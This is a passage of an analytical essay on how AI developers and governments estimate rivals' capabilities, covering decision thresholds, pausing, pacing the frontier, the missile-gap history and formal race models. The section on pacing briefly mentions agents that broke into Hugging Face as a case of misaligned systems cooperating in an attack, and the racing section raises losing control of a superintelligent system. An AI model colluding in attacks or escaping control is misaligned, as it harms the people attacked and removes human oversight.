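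The effect sizes don't carry over to companies or governments. Most participants were students judging other students, and any one student is fairly typical of that group, whereas a laboratory that has just done something first is probably not typical of laboratories. Students also had no reason to doubt what the experimenters told them about others, unless they suspected the experiment was a trick. A developer that sees no sign of a rival's model has to consider that the rival may be hiding it, so a developer is sometimes right to give little weight to evidence about others, even where a student would be wrong to do so.

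Organisations can also do things that students answering a questionnaire can't, such as assign somebody to study the rival full time. But the people in them also have motives that the experiments left out, such as Compton's wish to speed up the American project, so the experiments can't show how much such a motive distorts an estimate.

Experience may not correct these errors. Moore and Healy gave participants full results after every quiz, and their comparisons did not improve over 18 rounds. *Unskilled and optimistic* reports that competitive bridge players predicted better results than they got, although they knew how good they were relative to others and received accurate feedback after each session. That study tested people's forecasts of their own results, so it is only indirect evidence about how they judge rivals.

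None of these experiments tested professional intelligence analysts. Analysts have more training than students and more information about the people they judge, but Heuer noted that they get little systematic feedback.

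## Decisions that depend on the estimate

Suppose a hospital's head of security and the head of an AI company both think there is a 20 per cent chance that a foreign rival has a model as good at hacking as the best American one. The hospital should repair its systems as if the rival had the model, but the company should probably not abandon a safety pause on the same estimate, because their mistakes would have different consequences.

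### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the rival has the capability. Acting as if the rival has it is a mistake if the rival doesn't, and that mistake costs *O*. Ignoring the possibility is a mistake if the rival does have it, and that costs *U*. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − *p*) × *O*, and the expected cost of ignoring is *p* × *U*. Acting is cheaper when:

*p* × *U* > (1 − *p*) × *O*, or *p* > *O* ÷ (*O* + *U*)

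Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put a price on a catastrophe to use the formula. These costs are illustrative:

| Action | Cost of assuming wrongly (*O*) | Cost of ignoring wrongly (*U*) | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching software | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Dropping a safety pause | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Publishing a dangerous model because rivals have one | 10 | 1 | 91% |

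*U* should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If patching stops one attack in four, *U* falls from 20 to 5 and the threshold rises from 5 to 17 per cent. The probability to compare with the threshold depends on how long acting takes. In the earlier illustrative figures, a typical Chinese developer has a 2 per cent chance of matching a new American capability on announcement day and a 43 per cent chance six months later. A hospital that needs six months for repairs should use the 43 per cent figure and start at once.

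People can also get the answer they want by choosing the values of *O* and *U*. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, thought that technologists in a democracy should only measure risk, and that elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies now do both and use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety standards. Their objection applies even if a company's estimate of China's capabilities is perfect, because the company would still be choosing *O* and *U* for everyone else.

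### Withholding or releasing

People often argue that keeping a secret is pointless if the other side already knows it. This was a good argument for dropping radar foil over Germany once Britain had intercepted a message showing that the Germans knew about the foil. It was also a fair argument for releasing GPT-2, which several groups had already copied.

The case for releasing a model because a rival already has a similar one is much weaker when the model can build software exploits. The effects of a release depend on everyone who could then use the model, so certainty about one rival's capabilities doesn't justify it. In April 2026, OpenAI had a model not far behind Claude Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had published its model's weights because of this, it would have made the model available to every criminal group in the world, and OpenAI's similar model would not have made that any safer.

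Secrecy also slows a rival that learns from the leader's released models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind another rider. The term covers distillation, leaked techniques, stolen secrets and efficiency gains that American companies have already proven. If drafting saves Chinese developers six months and American companies hold their models back six months longer, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the best models on each side might hardly change.

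The estimate matters less when a developer has an option between full secrecy and full release, as it often does. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, which was useful whether or not a rival had an equivalent.

### Pausing

Anthropic once pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

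To apply such a rule, a company has to estimate how capable its competitors' unreleased models are. Comparing its own newest internal model with a competitor's public one overstates its lead by however long the competitor keeps models internal before releasing them. A test by an outsider with access to both companies' internal models would be better evidence.

The company also has to decide which competitors to count. In the earlier illustrative figures, a close American rival has a 69 per cent chance of matching a new capability by announcement day. With a threshold of 50 per cent, an American company would drop its pause because of another American company, but not because of the typical Chinese developer. If two equally advanced companies both follow this rule, neither will pause, even if each would gladly pause if the other did too.

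In 2025 OpenAI added a related clause to its safety framework, saying that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). The trigger here is a public release, so OpenAI doesn't have to guess what a competitor has in private. But the clause still lets the least careful developer weaken the others' standards.

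#### How much slowing the American lead allows

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry should slow down. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how misaligned systems could cooperate in an attack. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among democracies, then agreements with authoritarian governments. But he warned that pacing among democracies would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes" (quoted in Qian). If American companies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

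If China's pace stays the same, a country that develops AI at half speed for a year loses six months of its lead. With a seven-month lead, it could continue at half speed for 14 months before China caught up. With a four-month lead, it could do so for eight months.

Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, but every published estimate of the current American lead is under a year. So by his own account, democracies could not get all the time he wants by slowing alone. They would need a larger lead or slower progress in China. He favours chip controls and measures against distillation and model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and these might help with both.

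Anthropic's own delays have been short compared with that lead. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, and said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, so even someone who accepts Amodei's limit could support a longer delay, though Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may be the tighter constraint.

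ChinaTalk doubts that China would keep its pace if American developers slowed down. It estimates that Chinese developers' lag would roughly double if they could not follow American work, and a rival that depends on following will slow somewhat when the leader does. ChinaTalk still expects limits on American computing power or research methods to shrink the American lead. It rightly treats these limits separately from longer delays before release, which don't slow research.

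Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether a lead should be measured in months. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research is hard to divide among more machines, he estimates that the company's advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. An American company could therefore give up part of its lead to work on safety and win it back later.

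Parrack also calculates how much computing power would be left for running AI systems across the economy and the armed forces. If China has 1 unit of computing power and spends half on research, an American company could match that research with half a unit of America's 9. The United States would then have 8.5 units left and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American companies each matched China's research, the ratio would fall to 14 to 1. The argument also depends on the chip controls holding. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models or the methods, and he wants to use some of the time gained from pacing to improve security.

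Qian raises a more basic objection. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer. The policies implied that a larger lead was always better. If so, no estimate of China's capabilities could justify a slowdown, and people could always argue against regulation by saying the US must get ahead first.

She also examines why people expect China to catch up. One reason is that Chinese researchers return from America, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Another is China's data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and companies in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. She argues persuasively that these advantages would not let China overtake America during a short slowdown. Her argument does not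 settle how long a slowdown could safely last, whereas Amodei's limit is at least an answer, though an uncertain one. Officials could use her point to improve his rule by stating in advance what lead would be enough.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American intelligence agencies then tried to estimate how many of these missiles the Soviets would build.

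| When made | Soviet intercontinental missiles expected |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 at the latest |
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961, though the agencies disagreed |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 |

The estimate of August 1958 described what Soviet technology and industry could produce if the country tried, but politicians treated it as a forecast of what the country would soon have. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages.

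The Soviet Union could probably have built many more missiles. But the first model was enormous, needed large exposed launch sites, and used liquid oxygen, which boils away, so it couldn't be kept fueled. Soviet leaders built a few and waited for better designs, while putting more effort into shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. The Americans had overestimated how hard the Soviets were trying, as they had earlier overestimated Germany's effort to build an atomic bomb.

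Photographs from American spy satellites, which began returning film in August 1960, did most to correct the estimates. Kennedy had already expanded American missile programmes by September 1961, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false estimate can't have been the only reason for this deployment, since most of it came after the correction. The armed forces and Congress had their own reasons to want missiles.

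Officials should not always discount frightening estimates, because an intelligence service that corrects its last mistake too strongly will make the opposite one. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared later American forecasts of Soviet missile deployments with the actual numbers and found most of them too low. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

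The two American responses to the same estimate also had different thresholds. Keeping more bombers ready to take off was fairly cheap, easy to reverse, and valuable if the gap was real, so even a small probability justified it. Officials needed a higher probability to justify a thousand new missiles, which cost much more and gave the Soviet Union a reason to build its own.

### Racing

President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States can't afford to lose its lead (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Amodei disagrees with him about pacing but shares part of the fear. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

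The argument for racing is strongest if one assumes that the first state with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, could defeat every other state. The consequences of underestimating a rival would then be irreversible. *U* would be enormous and the threshold close to zero, so even a 1 per cent chance that China was ahead would justify an all-out effort.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that the same assumption makes *O* enormous too. If a system could defeat a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it could destroy the state that built it. A rival that expected such a system might attack before it was finished. They add that the winning government, or whoever controlled the system, could use it to escape democratic checks at home. Since both losses are then enormous, the threshold could be anywhere.

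Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it thinks the other will. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and restraint while its rival races at 0. It loses 1 if it races when its rival would have held back, and 2 if it holds back when its rival races, so it should race only if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is above one in three. If the state valued racing alone at 5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. It should then race whatever it believed about its rival, and better intelligence would not change its decision. Much of the argument about an AI race is about which of these games the two countries are playing.

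If Katzke and Futerman are right, overestimating a rival can start a race that neither side wanted. They use the Manhattan Project as a warning, and it also shows how hard such a race is to stop. The Allies began building the bomb largely because they feared a German one. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had no serious programme, he left Los Alamos, but the project continued. By then its leaders had other uses for the bomb. A government that starts an AI race because of an estimate should therefore decide at the outset what evidence would make it stop.

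The relevant estimate is whether China is racing to superintelligence, which is a question about its intentions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear bent on racing, but they worry that an American race could provoke China into it. They also note that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could both conclude from the same evidence that they would win a war.

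The risk of underestimating China is a good reason to take precautions that would be useful even if China is behind, such as protecting models from theft. It is a much weaker reason to skip safety work, because a faster programme prevents defeat by China only if its developers can control the AI they build.

### What race models find about information

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, knowing a rival's true progress does not always make the race safer.

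Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

Suppose two teams both know that one leads by *d*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower can win only by setting its own more than *d* lower, which gives it a payoff of just under *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will therefore cut corners to win if *s* is above *d*/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to *d*/*e*, or chooses full safety if its lead is at least *e*. With *e* at its maximum of 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead accepts a 40 per cent chance of disaster, and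 one that is only 0.1 ahead accepts 90 per cent.

If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the lead averages one third and the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of one half, and the average chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that information increases the danger.

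Their equations include an important exception, an example in which learning about the rival makes the race safer. When *e* is one half, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing, 56 per cent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both. The last two figures are the relevant comparison because real developers know a good deal about their own models.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They found that teams can compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may cut safety to get ahead when they discover they are close. Races in the model were usually more dangerous when a small lead was enough to win. By this reasoning, evidence that China is well behind would reduce the pressure on American companies, but evidence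 that OpenAI and Anthropic are level could increase it.

The teams in Armstrong's model may be ignorant, but they are never misled, unlike an official who believes in a nonexistent missile gap. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead but thinks it is 0.1 ahead will choose a safety level of 0.1 when its actual lead would have allowed 0.6. The warning that information is dangerous is therefore not a reason to leave a false belief in place.

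### Replacing inference with evidence

Better evidence is worth most when it could change the decision. Knowing for certain what the rival has would remove the expected loss from the better guess, which is the smaller of *p* × *U* and (1 − *p*) × *O*. If *U* and *O* are both 1, certainty is worth 0.02 when *p* is 2 per cent and 0.37 when *p* is 37 per cent. In the earlier illustrative figures, a Chinese developer has a 2 per cent chance of having a match on announcement day if it releases models quickly, and a 37 per cent chance if it hides them for six months. An intelligence agency therefore has more to gain from studying a developer that may be hiding its models.

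*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a permanent body to track adversaries' AI progress and plan for events such as the theft of a model. The body would be part of a government project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals people at every kind of mental work. Keeping this work separate from the engineers would be sensible, since Jones found in the Second World War that experts relied too much on their own results. But an intelligence body can have interests too, and American agencies disagreed about Soviet missiles in ways that partly matched their budget interests.

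She also proposes a separate project to develop ways of verifying an international agreement, including controls built into AI chips. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts want a deal like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to prepare for international coordination on the pace of automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the official AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and having national AI institutes develop the technical means together.

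Amodei says any agreement with authoritarian governments must deal with the risk that they secretly break it, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, justifies his concern. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. Their expectation seems doubtful after Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, whose developers said dangerous skills had come from general training. Inspectors could more easily check how many chips a data centre has and how much it uses them than what the resulting model can do, so an agreement to limit computing power would be easier to verify than one not to develop a particular capability.

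The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could measure capability more directly. They would have access much like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If rival companies accepted the same evaluators, the evaluators could tell each company whether the others were keeping to a shared limit, without revealing the others' methods. They could also avoid publishing exactly how close the companies were, since the race models suggest that publishing this might be dangerous. This could address the fear of a secret Chinese lead only if Chinese developers accepted similar evaluators.

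One of the open research questions in Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is how to measure the American lead. The paper also discusses a world without an agreement, in which countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. This arrangement would be stable only if each country could see what the others were doing. Security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch each other's progress. A company that kept every spy out would protect its lead, but foreign governments would then have to infer its capabilities from their own results.
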